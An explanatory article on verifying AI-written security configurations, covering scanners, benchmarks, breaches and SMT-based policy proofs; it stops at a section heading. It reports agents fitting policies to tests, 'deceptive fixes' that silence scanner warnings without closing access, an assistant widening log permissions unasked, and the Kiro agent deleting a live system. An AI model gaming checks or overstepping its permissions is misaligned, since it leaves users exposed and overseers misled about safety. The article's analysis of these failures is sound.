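# Can AI-written security protocols and configurations be trusted? Verification, testing and the limits of learning from past breaches

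## What do AI systems write for security, and what would it take to trust it?

A security configuration is the group of settings that control who or what may reach a computer system, such as firewall rules, access policies, and the templates companies use to build their cloud servers. A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages meant to provide secrecy or authentication (assurance of who is at the other end), even if an attacker interferes with the messages. Both are short but consequential, and for decades specialists wrote them by hand. Language models, which are programs that produce text or code from requests in ordinary words, now write them too.

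It is much easier to see whether an AI-written protocol or configuration works than whether it keeps out everyone it should. The answer depends on which security property someone claims for it, against which attacker, and under which assumptions.

### What the models write

A firewall rule specifies which network traffic to let through, based on its source, destination and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine). Help Net Security's *Turning plain language into firewall rules* (2026) describes a New York University prototype that starts from an everyday sentence, such as a request to let a department reach an online service during business hours. The language model only fills in a structured record of sources, destinations, protocols and times. Conventional software then turns the record into firewall commands. Even in this narrow role, the model can misread the request or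 omit part of it, which can make the resulting rule wrong.

Infrastructure-as-code consists of text files that declare servers, storage, networks and permissions, which a tool then creates as written. These files often contain access policies, which list the actions a person or program may perform and the resources they may perform them on. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published a worked example when it launched a policy-writing tool, *IAM Policy Autopilot*. In the example, a developer asks an AI coding assistant for a small program that uploads files to encrypted storage. The assistant writes the program and calls the tool, which derives a policy from the code by fixed rules. The assistant then adapts that policy for a template. The tool's policy allows uploads to every storage bucket, and the assistant narrows this to the one new bucket. But it also widens a permission to write logs from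 one region and one account to any region and any account, which the developer's request did not call for. AWS warns that the tool prioritises working applications over minimal permissions and that assistants may alter its policies, and it advises a review before deployment.

Protocol descriptions are even shorter. Anderson and Needham write in *Programming Satan's Computer* that a protocol usually has two to five messages, each described in a line showing who sends what to whom and under which key. They observe that researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a program of that size might seem easy to get right.

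### One request, one rule

Suppose a manager types "let the support team reach the server", and a language model returns this fragment for Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool:

```
ingress {
  description = "Support team access"
  protocol    = "tcp"
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

Port 22 is the standard port for remote login, and the last line gives the permitted source addresses. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash sets how many leading bits must match, so a range ending in /n covers 2^(32−n) addresses. A range ending in /32 is a single address, and a range ending in /0 covers all 4,294,967,296. The rule therefore opens remote login to every IPv4 address on the internet. This choice has some logic, because the request gave no addresses and only a range covering all of them was certain to include the support team.

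Four separate questions apply to this fragment:

1. Is it well formed?
2. Does it do what the manager asked?
3. Does it forbid what it must forbid?
4. Does it hold against an attacker who adapts?

The rule is well formed. Terraform has a command that checks this, and HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* defines "valid" as correct syntax and internal consistency, for instance in attribute names and value types. An address range that covers the whole internet is still a valid address range. The rule also does what the manager asked, since a support engineer who tries to connect gets a login prompt. For much ordinary software, these two checks could be about enough.

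The trouble is with the unstated half of the request, that other people should stay out. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". It is hard to show that a system meets such a requirement, because the demonstration has to cover every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that such faults last because normal use rarely includes attempts on improper access paths, and so does not reveal them. The support team could work through the open rule for years without seeing an error message. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default and granting it explicitly. The rule above is an explicit grant, so it formally follows that principle, but it defeats the purpose by leaving access open to other people.

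AWS's *Cleanup risky open admin ports in Security Groups* rates unrestricted access to login ports as a significant risk, because the machines behind them are often unpatched and attackers can try passwords in bulk. It recommends using a management service that needs no open inbound port or, failing that, allowing access only from specified addresses.

Suppose the company takes the second course and replaces the range with 203.0.113.0/24, the 256 addresses of the support office. The rule now blocks the addresses it should. An attacker who still wants to reach the server will look for another way in, perhaps by taking over a computer in the support office and connecting from there. The fourth question is about attackers like this, who study the defence before choosing what to do.

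Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip, and gave the machines the key to check it. The scheme worked for honest customers and rejected wrong PINs. Then a criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He didn't need to break the encryption, because nothing in the design tied the PIN to the account.

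A security claim has to be about worst-case performance, because the attacker chooses the input. Average-case performance is the result to expect over inputs that arrive with their usual frequencies, while worst-case performance is the result on the most damaging possible input. A firewall that wrongly admits exactly one of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses is close to perfect on average, and a tester who tries a million addresses at random has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the bad one. An attacker who holds that address needs only one attempt. In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier draws the same distinction between reliable programs, which must withstand random faults, and secure programs, which face an intelligent adversary who wants them to fail at the worst possible time.

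### Writing down what must never happen

Nobody can check an unspoken requirement, so someone has to state it. A specification is a precise statement of what a configuration, protocol or program must and must not do. For the server it might have two clauses. Let S be the 256 addresses of the support office:

- every address in S can connect on port 22;
- for every address a, if the firewall accepts a on port 22, then a is in S.

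The second clause is an invariant, a rule that must hold in every state or for every input. A counterexample is a concrete input or sequence of events that breaks a claimed property. The address 198.51.100.7 is a counterexample for the rule as the model first wrote it, because the firewall accepts it even though it is not in S. Since a single counterexample refutes the invariant, no number of correctly handled connections can prove it. The first clause matters as well, because a firewall that blocks everything satisfies the invariant but leaves the support team unable to work.

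The manager spoke of people, but the specification refers only to addresses. How much that difference matters depends on the threat model, a statement of the powers and limits of the attacker that a system is claimed to resist. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, uses a threat model to identify the threats of concern and to put other threats explicitly out of scope. The usual model for the internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network, and so can read, remove or change any message and forge new ones, but that the machines at either end have not been compromised.

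Under that threat model, an attacker on the path between office and server can send packets that carry an office address and can read the replies. The narrowed rule's address filter does not stop this attacker, so only the login protocol protects the server. Whether the rule is secure can be judged only against a specified attacker. It is a good defence against a stranger elsewhere on the internet who just tries the port. The threat model does not include the hijacked office computer, so a proof of security under these assumptions would not cover it.

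### Tests, scans and proofs

There are three common ways to check a configuration before anyone relies on it. A test runs the system on some inputs and compares the results with what should happen, for instance by attempting a login from the office and another from somewhere else. A static scanner runs nothing and compares the text of the configuration with a list of known bad patterns. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input the model covers. ("Model" here means a mathematical description of the system and has nothing to do with language models.)

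Security scanners check for open login ports. Datadog's *Security group with unrestricted access to SSH* describes a check on files for Ansible, another tool that can create cloud firewall rules from text. The check flags any rule whose ports include 22 and whose source is a public range such as 0.0.0.0/0. It does not read Terraform files, but it would flag the first version of the rule if someone wrote the same settings for Ansible. Tenable's *Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0* is more literal. It gives administrators a command that lists inbound rules whose source is exactly 0.0.0.0/0, and tells them to change the source to some other range or delete the rule. The command would miss a pair of rules with the sources 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which each cover half of the internet's addresses and together admit everybody. A language model that revises its output until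 a warning disappears could produce such a pair without malicious intent.

To prove the invariant, a program translates it and the rule into logic, then checks whether the firewall accepts any address outside S. If it does, the program returns such an address as a counterexample. Otherwise, the invariant holds for all 4.3 billion addresses, and the program has shown this without trying each one. The table shows the result of each check on four versions of the rule.

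| Permitted source | Syntax check | Test: login from the office | Scan for exactly 0.0.0.0/0 | Proof that nobody outside S gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0/0 | valid | works | warning | fails, with a counterexample |
| 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 | valid | works | no warning | fails, with a counterexample |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | valid | works | no warning | succeeds |
| none (no rule at all) | valid | fails | no warning | succeeds |

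A second test, from an address outside the office, would have exposed the faults in the first two versions, but a tester has to think of running it, and finding a subtler fault requires choosing the right address. A scan takes little effort and needs no specification, but it finds only problems that someone has already listed. A proof covers the most cases but requires the most preparation. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, says in its guide to the method that the guarantee depends on what the engineers modelled and specified, and that a mathematically correct system can still do harm if the specification overlooks a requirement. For example, if another team has attached a second, looser rule to the same server, a proof about the first rule alone is still true but of little use. Thoughtworks therefore presents verification as a complement to testing and code review.

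### Why the question became pressing in 2026

When one person writes a security rule and a colleague approves it, either may notice a requirement that the request left unstated. Software agents, language models that carry out a series of steps with tools, can remove both chances to notice it. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announced a tool for proving properties of access policies, describes agents that can "autonomously draft, refactor, and deploy policies", and warns that an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests, only for the policy to fail in production. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a research survey, lists generating and applying security rules among the tasks such agents perform.

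Products differ in how much they leave to a person. *Build AI-assisted firewall workflows with Ansible Automation Platform* (Zdyb, 2026) describes a workflow with human approvals, using the example of a request to let one named machine reach a database on port 5432. That request leaves far less to guess than "let the support team reach the server" because it specifies the machine and the port. *FireMon Agentic AI helps teams investigate access and prepare policy changes* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that FireMon's agents investigate requests and prepare firewall changes, while the customer's staff keep authority over the changes. Microsoft's agent creates new access policies in report-only mode and needs an administrator's approval before it changes existing ones.

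In TechCentral's *Check Point swaps static rules for agentic AI*, the chief technology officer of Check Point, a firewall maker, describes security teams stating an intent and agents creating and tightening the rules autonomously, within preset limits and under human oversight. The same announcement gives the commercial reason, which is that a single change request can take two to four weeks by hand. Tufin, a competitor, says in Help Net Security's *Tufin introduces AI agents to take on network security work* (2026) that agents already make changes "at machine speed, often with limited human oversight". These vendors are describing their own market and don't report how many changes go live without review, so their accounts are better evidence of where the products are heading than of common practice.

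A disputed incident at Amazon gives some idea of the stakes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system without needing a second person's approval. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and resulted from a misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual changes. But a misconfigured role is a faulty security configuration. By Amazon's account, an engineer had broader permissions than anyone expected, and this came to light only when a tool used them. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access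 to production systems.

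## How often are AI-written configurations insecure?

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) found that AI-written infrastructure-as-code drew about 3.5 times as many security warnings per resource as human-written files of similar size. (A resource is anything a file creates, such as a server, a storage bucket or a firewall rule.) But a warning does not necessarily mean that an attacker could get in, and about half of Shaw's requests asked for something insecure. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) reports pass rates from 0% to 92.5% for a single model, depending on the wording of the request and the tool that judged the result. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what the tools count.

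### What a scanner counts

Most of these numbers come from static scanners. A scanner parses the file into resources and their settings, then checks each resource against every rule for its type. A rule for storage buckets, for instance, might check whether the file contains a setting that turns on encryption. Each failed rule produces a finding, so a bucket with only a name can produce several findings, one for each missing protection.

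Security scanners differ in what they count as good practice. Vargas and colleagues ran two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the same Terraform files. Checkov tests files against policies on matters such as encryption, access control and logging, while Trivy grades problems by severity. When the request spelled out the security requirements in detail, 124 of 134 files by Claude Opus 4 had no Trivy finding of medium severity or above, but only 31 passed every Checkov rule. The most common Checkov failures across all models were storage buckets without event notifications (583 cases) and buckets without a copy in a second region (534). Notifications can help with monitoring and second copies with disaster recovery, but the lack of either doesn't give an outsider access.

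Scanners also miss faults. No scanner can tell from the text whether the support office owns the addresses 203.0.113.0/24, or whether another team has attached a looser rule to the same server. Vargas and colleagues note that neither of their tools can detect faults that depend on the running system. Simple pattern matching also causes false alarms. *GenSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GLITCH, a scanner that can mistake the string 000000000 for the unrestricted address 0.0.0.0.

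### AI-written files against human-written ones

A count of findings in AI-written files is hard to interpret unless the same tools are also run on human-written files, which often have weaknesses too. Li and colleagues cite one survey in which 10% to 40% of scripts, depending on the project, had at least one security weakness, and another in which the range was 18% to 33%. Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, compares AI-written files with human-written ones.

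It consists of 100 requests, 60 for a single service and 40 for architectures with many components. Shaw gave them to nine models from six vendors. Two of the models also ran in additional reasoning modes, which brought the total to 12 configurations. In a standing instruction, Shaw told each model to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code, but did not mention security. The models produced 1,196 of a possible 1,200 files, in which three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) reported 38,803 findings. Shaw then ran the same scanners, with the same settings, on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

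The measure is density, the total number of findings from the three scanners divided by the number of resources in the file. Without the division, a model that wrote less would look safer. Phi-3, a small model, had the fewest findings because it produced almost no usable infrastructure, but Shaw estimates that it had the most findings per resource.

Even after dividing by resources, file size affects the comparison, because larger files tend to have fewer findings per resource. Human-written files with one resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, and those with twenty or more averaged 1.10. If a model and a person were equally careful, but the model wrote only one-resource files and the person wrote only files with twenty or more, the model would look about 4.1 times worse (4.51 / 1.10). In the real collections, human files averaged 5.31 resources, compared with about 3 for the models'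 simple files and about 50 for their complex ones. Shaw therefore compared files only with others in the same size band.

| Resources in the file | AI density as a multiple of human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Across the bands, all 12 configurations had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. For the largest files, a gap at least as big as the observed one would occur about 6% of the time even if there were no real difference between models and people, so the data for those files are inconclusive.

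The gap is widest in the smallest files, which Shaw says are the least likely to be reviewed carefully because a five-line storage definition looks obviously correct. But the figure of 4.9 may be too high. Shaw's program for counting resources under-counted in two file formats, CloudFormation and Kubernetes, where it found only about one resource per AI-written file. Under-counting inflates density and moves files into the smallest band. The program found about seven resources per file in the same general kinds of files in the human collection, so the error probably affects mostly the AI-written files. The program worked best on Terraform, which accounts for 836 of the AI-written files, so it would be useful to compare Terraform files alone, matched by size.

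Shaw also tested whether more reasoning helps. Some vendors offer extended thinking, a mode in which the model generates intermediate reasoning before its answer. This mode lowered density by 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 on the 60 simple requests. An added instruction to reason step by step lowered it by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The 13.2% result is fragile, because no difference between reasoning modes of the same model remained statistically significant after Shaw corrected for testing 66 pairs of configurations. The extended mode also ran at a higher randomness setting, because the vendor requires it. Even if the reduction is real, it would lower a ratio of 3.5 only to about 3.0.

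The model was free to use the reasoning mode but barely did. The median simple answer involved 29 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) in an output of nearly 900. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what longer reasoning would achieve.

### What the requests asked for

Of the 100 requests, 52 were for an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open login port. A model that responds to one of these by allowing access from any address (0.0.0.0/0) has followed its instructions. Another 33 specified some protection, such as a private bucket. Only 15 described a function without mentioning security, like the manager's request to let the support team reach the server.

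The first version of Shaw's paper described all the requests as functional. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found the error by auditing the published files. Chauhan's own classification has 49 insecure requests, 41 protective and 10 purely functional. Shaw corrected the paper and recalculated the results under both classifications. With the insecure requests removed, every configuration still had 2.4 to 4.2 times the human density, so obedience to bad instructions cannot account for the whole gap.

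The purely functional requests would show what a model does by default. For these requests, the ratio is 4.0 under Shaw's classification and 2.5 under Chauhan's. Both are well above 1, but with 10 to 15 requests, the size of the effect depends on who classifies them. Shaw therefore makes no claim about defaults.

Shaw did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings. Two of the three scanners rated severity, and of their 24,786 findings, 18% were critical or high and half were low or informational. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models passed a check against the cloud providers' schemas, so most would have needed repairs before any cloud accepted them, and repairs can add or remove faults.

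The human-written templates are an imperfect comparison too. Many of the 634 are curated examples, and nobody wrote them in response to Shaw's requests. They could be tidier or more skeletal than ordinary company code, and Shaw doesn't claim to know which.

Finally, the models tested predate the strongest ones of late 2026. The benchmark itself shows signs of progress. On the simple requests, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a median of 3.0 findings per resource, against 6.9 for the older GPT-4o. The median for human-written templates across all sizes was 1.0. It seems safe to conclude that templates from this generation of models drew more warnings than human-written ones. The factor of 3.5 is a rough estimate, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current models without a new measurement.

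### What changes when someone asks for security

Vargas and colleagues gave seven models 17 Terraform tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks, each in three versions, for 3,570 runs in all. One version did not mention security, one added general guidelines such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and one listed the individual scanner rules and the settings that satisfy them.

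When the request did not mention security, almost nothing passed. General guidelines raised Claude Opus 4 from 4 to 102 passes on Trivy, out of 134 files, and the detailed list raised it to 124. The last gain came partly from giving the model the rules that the scanner would later apply, so it shows that the model can follow a list of requirements, not that it can think of them itself. GPT-5.4 went from 2 passes to 51 with general guidelines but fell to 24 with the detailed list, which led it to build more elaborate configurations with dependencies that Trivy could not resolve. The four small open models stayed near zero throughout. One of them, WizardCoder, wrote well-formed Terraform 77.8% of the time but never passed Checkov.

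In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a harder test. They collected 89 insecure patterns from real scripts on GitHub and wrote a request based on each one, such as a request to protect a password with SHA-1, an outdated algorithm. Only 7% of each model's outputs were fully secure. Adding the word "secure" to the request raised the share to at most 19%.

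Every request was designed to invite insecure code, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate how often everyday output is secure. The standard was also strict, since a leftover "TODO" comment counted as a weakness. The experiment does measure whether a model flags an insecure request, and mostly the models did not. ChatGPT returned insecure code without any warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini in 56%. When the request included the word "secure", the shares were still 44% and 34%. A user who asked for security and got no warning would have had little reason to check the code further.

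Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, went furthest in building requirements into the request. They asked 16 models for Ansible roles, which are reusable packages of setup instructions, for the web server Tomcat and the database MongoDB. Only 32 of the study's 278 roles were written by AI, one per model for each program, and the rest came from a public community collection. In a first round, which covered only Tomcat and gave no security guidance, 15 of the 16 models scored below the security average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were not far below it, as the AI-written roles scored between 0.55 and 0.67. But none of these roles used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords, and six did not set file permissions.

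In the next round, the request included good practice for Ansible and a hardening checklist from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), with 21 controls for Tomcat and 7 for MongoDB. Each item gave the exact setting, such as disabling the server's shutdown port by setting it to −1. Konala and colleagues then deployed the roles and ran the CIS audit tool on the live systems, which gives better evidence than scanning the text of the roles.

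Twelve of the 16 models failed, with problems that included syntax errors and incomplete code. Claude Opus 4 met 95.2% of the controls for Tomcat and 100% for MongoDB. The study counts three other models as successes, although one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 38.1% of the Tomcat controls. The best human-written roles met 23.8% of the controls for Tomcat and 42.9% for MongoDB.

The comparison favoured the model, which had the checklist in its instructions, while the human authors were writing for general use and may never have looked at it. Most of the human-written Tomcat roles lacked the template files in which the controls have to go. Each model also wrote only one role per program, so the percentages could change on a second attempt. Still, an organisation that has such a checklist can include it in the request with almost no effort, and the benefit seems to be large for a capable model.

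| Study and model | What counts as success | No request for security | General request | Requirements listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 | no Trivy finding of medium severity or above | 3% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Vargas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 | no failed Checkov rule | 0% | 3% | 23.1% |
| Firouzi and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | no weakness found by human reviewers | 7% | at most 19% | not tested |
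| Konala and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 | share of CIS controls met | not measured | not tested | 95.2% (Tomcat), 100% (MongoDB) |

Another option is to give the scanner's output to the model and ask for a revision. After one round, 61.4% of GPT-5.4's revised files passed Trivy, compared with 17.7% of its original files. Some of the revised files may pass without being any safer, for example if the model replaces 0.0.0.0/0 with two smaller ranges that together cover the same addresses. *TerraProbe* (2026), which examines AI repairs to Terraform, uses the term "deceptive fixes" and distinguishes removing a targeted finding from making a trustworthy repair.

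### Where the permissive settings come from

Shaw suggests that the gap plausibly comes from the training data, since models learn from public code, where permissive defaults are common. Konala and colleagues give a similar account. They add that training rewards valid, working code without evaluating its security, and that the standing instructions of the open-source coding tools they examined contain nothing about security practices.

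Public code is often permissive. *TerraProbe* cites a survey that found that 84.5% of Terraform repositories granted administrator rights by default. Training data can change how well a model recognises security weaknesses. After Li and colleagues trained CodeLlama, an older open model, on examples that pointed out weaknesses, its score for recognising them rose from about 0.3 to as much as 0.86, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

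Neither fact shows that public code caused the gap that Shaw measured. Shaw's human templates are also public code, so a model that imitated such code should match its density of findings, but these models exceeded it several times over. The explanation could still hold if the models learned mainly from worse material, such as tutorials and forum answers, but that needs separate evidence, and the little that exists is inconclusive. Firouzi and colleagues found that the two models' code had a text similarity of about 41% with accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and about 73% with each other. That counts against direct copying from those answers, though the two models could still have picked up the same habits elsewhere.

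Shaw also argues that 12 configurations from six vendors fell within a narrow band, 3.2–3.9, which suggests a shared cause. But the band widens to as much as 2.5–4.2 without the insecure requests, so some of the uniformity arose because all the models followed the same bad instructions. Models can also choose insecure settings without having learned from bad examples, because a permissive setting is the safest guess when a request omits a detail, as with the open login port. Training data probably contributes, but nobody has measured how much.

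### Exposed databases

None of these experiments involved real victims. The best-documented cases with real victims involved Supabase, which hosts databases for websites and apps. A typical Supabase app is designed so that the page in the visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key is safe to publish if the developer has properly set up Row Level Security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may read or change. Without those rules, anyone can use the key to access the tables.

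Early in 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz could read and alter the entire production database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. The database held about 30,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which an attacker could have used to take over any account. Moltbook secured it after Wiz reported the problem. The AI's role is unusually clear because the site's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he "didn't write one line of code", as SecurityBrief UK reports. In that statement, he didn't say what he had asked the AI for or whether it had warned him.

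The same fault has appeared on a much larger scale in apps from Lovable, a service that generates whole web applications from plain-language descriptions. A public vulnerability record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), states that weak row-level rules let anyone read or write tables on Lovable-generated sites. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

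Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes a survey of 159,041 Lovable projects, published in November 2026 by the German security firm Crissy Field. Of the 34,545 projects that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned database records without a login. That figure overstates the harm because some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public. Readable email addresses are a better indicator, and the researchers found them on 7,403 sites, about 21% of the Supabase projects. One database contained more than 1,000 passport records. Customers can change what Lovable generates, so the survey cannot establish that the AI wrote every faulty rule, but all of these projects used AI generation. Lovable described the issue as a wider database setup problem that affects Supabase users.

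In September 2026, the security firm UpGuard reported finding 16,326 databases with publicly readable tables in a study of about 300,000 web domains with signs of Supabase use. More than half of the databases contained personal data. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* describes a likely cause. After the Lovable reports, Supabase turned on row-level protection by default for tables that people create in its visual editor, but not for tables created by programs, which is how AI coding agents create them. An agent that leaves out the command to turn on protection therefore creates an open table, even if it has not copied a bad example.

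It is not known how many of the 16,326 databases AI created. Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that the sites have in common that AI agents created them, but Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports their caution that AI did not necessarily build all of them. The cautious version is easier to defend, since a readable table looks the same from outside whoever set it up. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) quotes Supabase's head of security as replying that its projects are "secure by default" and that customers control how they configure them.

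UpGuard also found databases where developers had turned on row-level protection but written faulty rules. A scanner that checks only whether the protection is on would miss these errors. Catching them requires a specification of who may read which rows.

A raw count of public AI-built apps doesn't show how many expose sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with AI coding tools, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data.

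### A token priced at a dollar

Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, lost money in February 2026 because of a different kind of faulty setting. Such services rely on an oracle, a component that supplies each asset's market price. After a configuration change, Moonwell's oracle priced a token called cbETH at about $1.12 when it was trading at around $2,200.

Borrowers on such a service deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral falls too far in value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral of equal value. At the wrong price, about a dollar of repayment bought a whole token. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH this way, and Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million of debt that the remaining collateral did not cover.

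The public record of the code change lists a Moonwell developer and Claude Opus 4.6 as co-authors, which shows that the AI took part but not which of them introduced the mistake. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor who at first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the same error. A different oracle misconfiguration had already cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million in November 2025, which supports his view. The faulty line went live because nothing in the process rejected it. The price fell by 99.95% in a single change, so even a crude invariant, such as a ban on any update that moves a price by more than half, would have stopped it.

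## Can an access rule be proved safe before it is used?

Moonwell's faulty update changed a single price, so one comparison could have been enough to reject it. An access policy is harder to check because it covers a vast number of possible requests and may be wrong about only one. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, can often check all these requests at once, before the policy takes effect. Amazon has run such checks on its customers' policies since at least 2018, and researchers now use them to measure how often language models write correct policies.

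### From a policy to a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, Amazon's policy checker, and explains the method using a university course with an exam and an answer sheet. A strict policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. A looser policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, cs240, except that students may not read the answers. The task is to determine whether the looser policy allows any access that the strict one does not.

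To find out, a program first turns each policy into a formula over the parts of a request. Every rule here concerns reading a file, so two variables are enough, p for the person's group and r for the file:

```
Strict = (p = student AND r = exam)
         OR (p = assistant AND (r = exam OR r = answers))

Loose  = (r is in cs240) AND NOT (p = student AND r = answers)
```

A policy can be written as a formula that a request satisfies exactly when the policy allows it. In general, at least one "allow" rule must match the request, and no "deny" rule can match it.

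The next step is to state the property, in this case that Loose allows nothing that Strict forbids. The program negates the property to describe a violation, Loose AND NOT Strict, and the solver looks for values of p and r that make this true. Many values do, and each solution is a counterexample to the property. For example, under Loose a student could read a class roster stored in the folder, and a stranger could read the answers.

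If no request satisfies the condition, the property is proved. To check the opposite, whether the looser policy shuts out anyone it should admit, the condition is Strict AND NOT Loose. Strict allows only requests for the exam and the answers, which are both in cs240. Loose could deny such a request only if a student were trying to read the answers, but Strict denies that too, so no request satisfies the condition. A solver finds such contradictions automatically, and this one proves that the looser policy admits everyone the strict one does.

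Each address range becomes a condition on an address's bits. The pair 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which the scan for 0.0.0.0/0 missed, becomes "the first bit is 0 or the first bit is 1". Every address satisfies that condition, so the solver finds an address outside the support office.

Formulas can also expose loopholes that are hard to see in the policy text. Backes and colleagues compare two versions of a policy for a message queue, both of which appear to allow messages only from a single source. In one version, the condition has the prefix "ForAllValues", which makes it mean "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source therefore passes, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly classifies this version as open to the world and the other as closed.

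### Three questions for a solver

In August 2026, Google released a verifier that applies this method to the Common Expression Language, a notation for writing short conditions, such as those that determine which programs a company's servers may run. The verifier uses the Z3 solver to answer three kinds of question.

| Question | What the solver looks for | What it means if there is no solution |
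|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | an input on which the old and new rules differ | the rewritten rule decides every case as before |
| Validity | an input that makes the rule false | the rule is true for every input |
| Invariant under assumptions | an input that fits the assumptions but breaks the assertion | the assertion holds whenever the assumptions do |

Google's example of equivalence is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production, meaning on the live system. An AI agent might try to shorten it:

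```
old:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
new:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

The symbol `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". `&&` is evaluated before `||`, just as multiplication is done before addition, so the new rule means "port 80 in production, or port 443 anywhere". The verifier returns the counterexample, port 443 with `is_prod` false. The agent should have written `is_prod && (port == 80 || port == 443)`. With the parentheses, the verifier confirms that the two rules are equivalent.

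To illustrate validity, Google describes an engineer who assumes that every request uses a port up to 80 or above 1024, and writes `request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`. The negation of this rule is true for ports 81 to 1024, so the verifier reports that the rule fails at port 81.

The third example concerns privileged workloads, which are programs with extended rights over the machine they run on. The policy applies the first line that matches:

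```
privileged AND in production  ->  allow
admin OR approved             ->  allow
anything else                 ->  deny
```

The invariant is that a requester who is not an administrator and has no approval must be denied. As a formula, the policy allows a request if (privileged AND in production) OR admin OR approved. The last two parts are false for this requester, so a privileged workload in production is enough to violate the invariant, and the verifier returns such a workload as a counterexample. Deleting the first line would repair the policy, since the remaining lines allow nothing without administrator rights or approval.

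### What random tests would miss

Random testing can miss the fault in the port rule. The rule fails on ports 81 to 1024, which are 944 of the 65,536 possible ports, or 1.44%. The chance that a test on one random port misses the fault is 0.9856, and the chance that 100 independent tests all miss it is 0.9856^100, or about 23%. If the rule failed on only one port, 100 random tests would miss the fault about 99.8% of the time, and a tester would need about 196,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

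That is three times the number of ports, so trying every port would be quicker. But trying every case stops being practical once a rule depends on more than the port. A port and an IPv4 source address together have 2^48 combinations, about 281 trillion.

Random testing is also a weak baseline to compare proof against. Anyone who read the rule would think to test the ports on either side of each boundary, and the test of port 81 would fail at once. A single test of port 443 outside production would expose the lost parentheses. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk whose presenters built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for access policies of this kind. That seems fair for a one-line rule. The case for proof is stronger when many rules interact, or when an AI agent has already fitted its policy to the available tests.

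### Millions of checks a day

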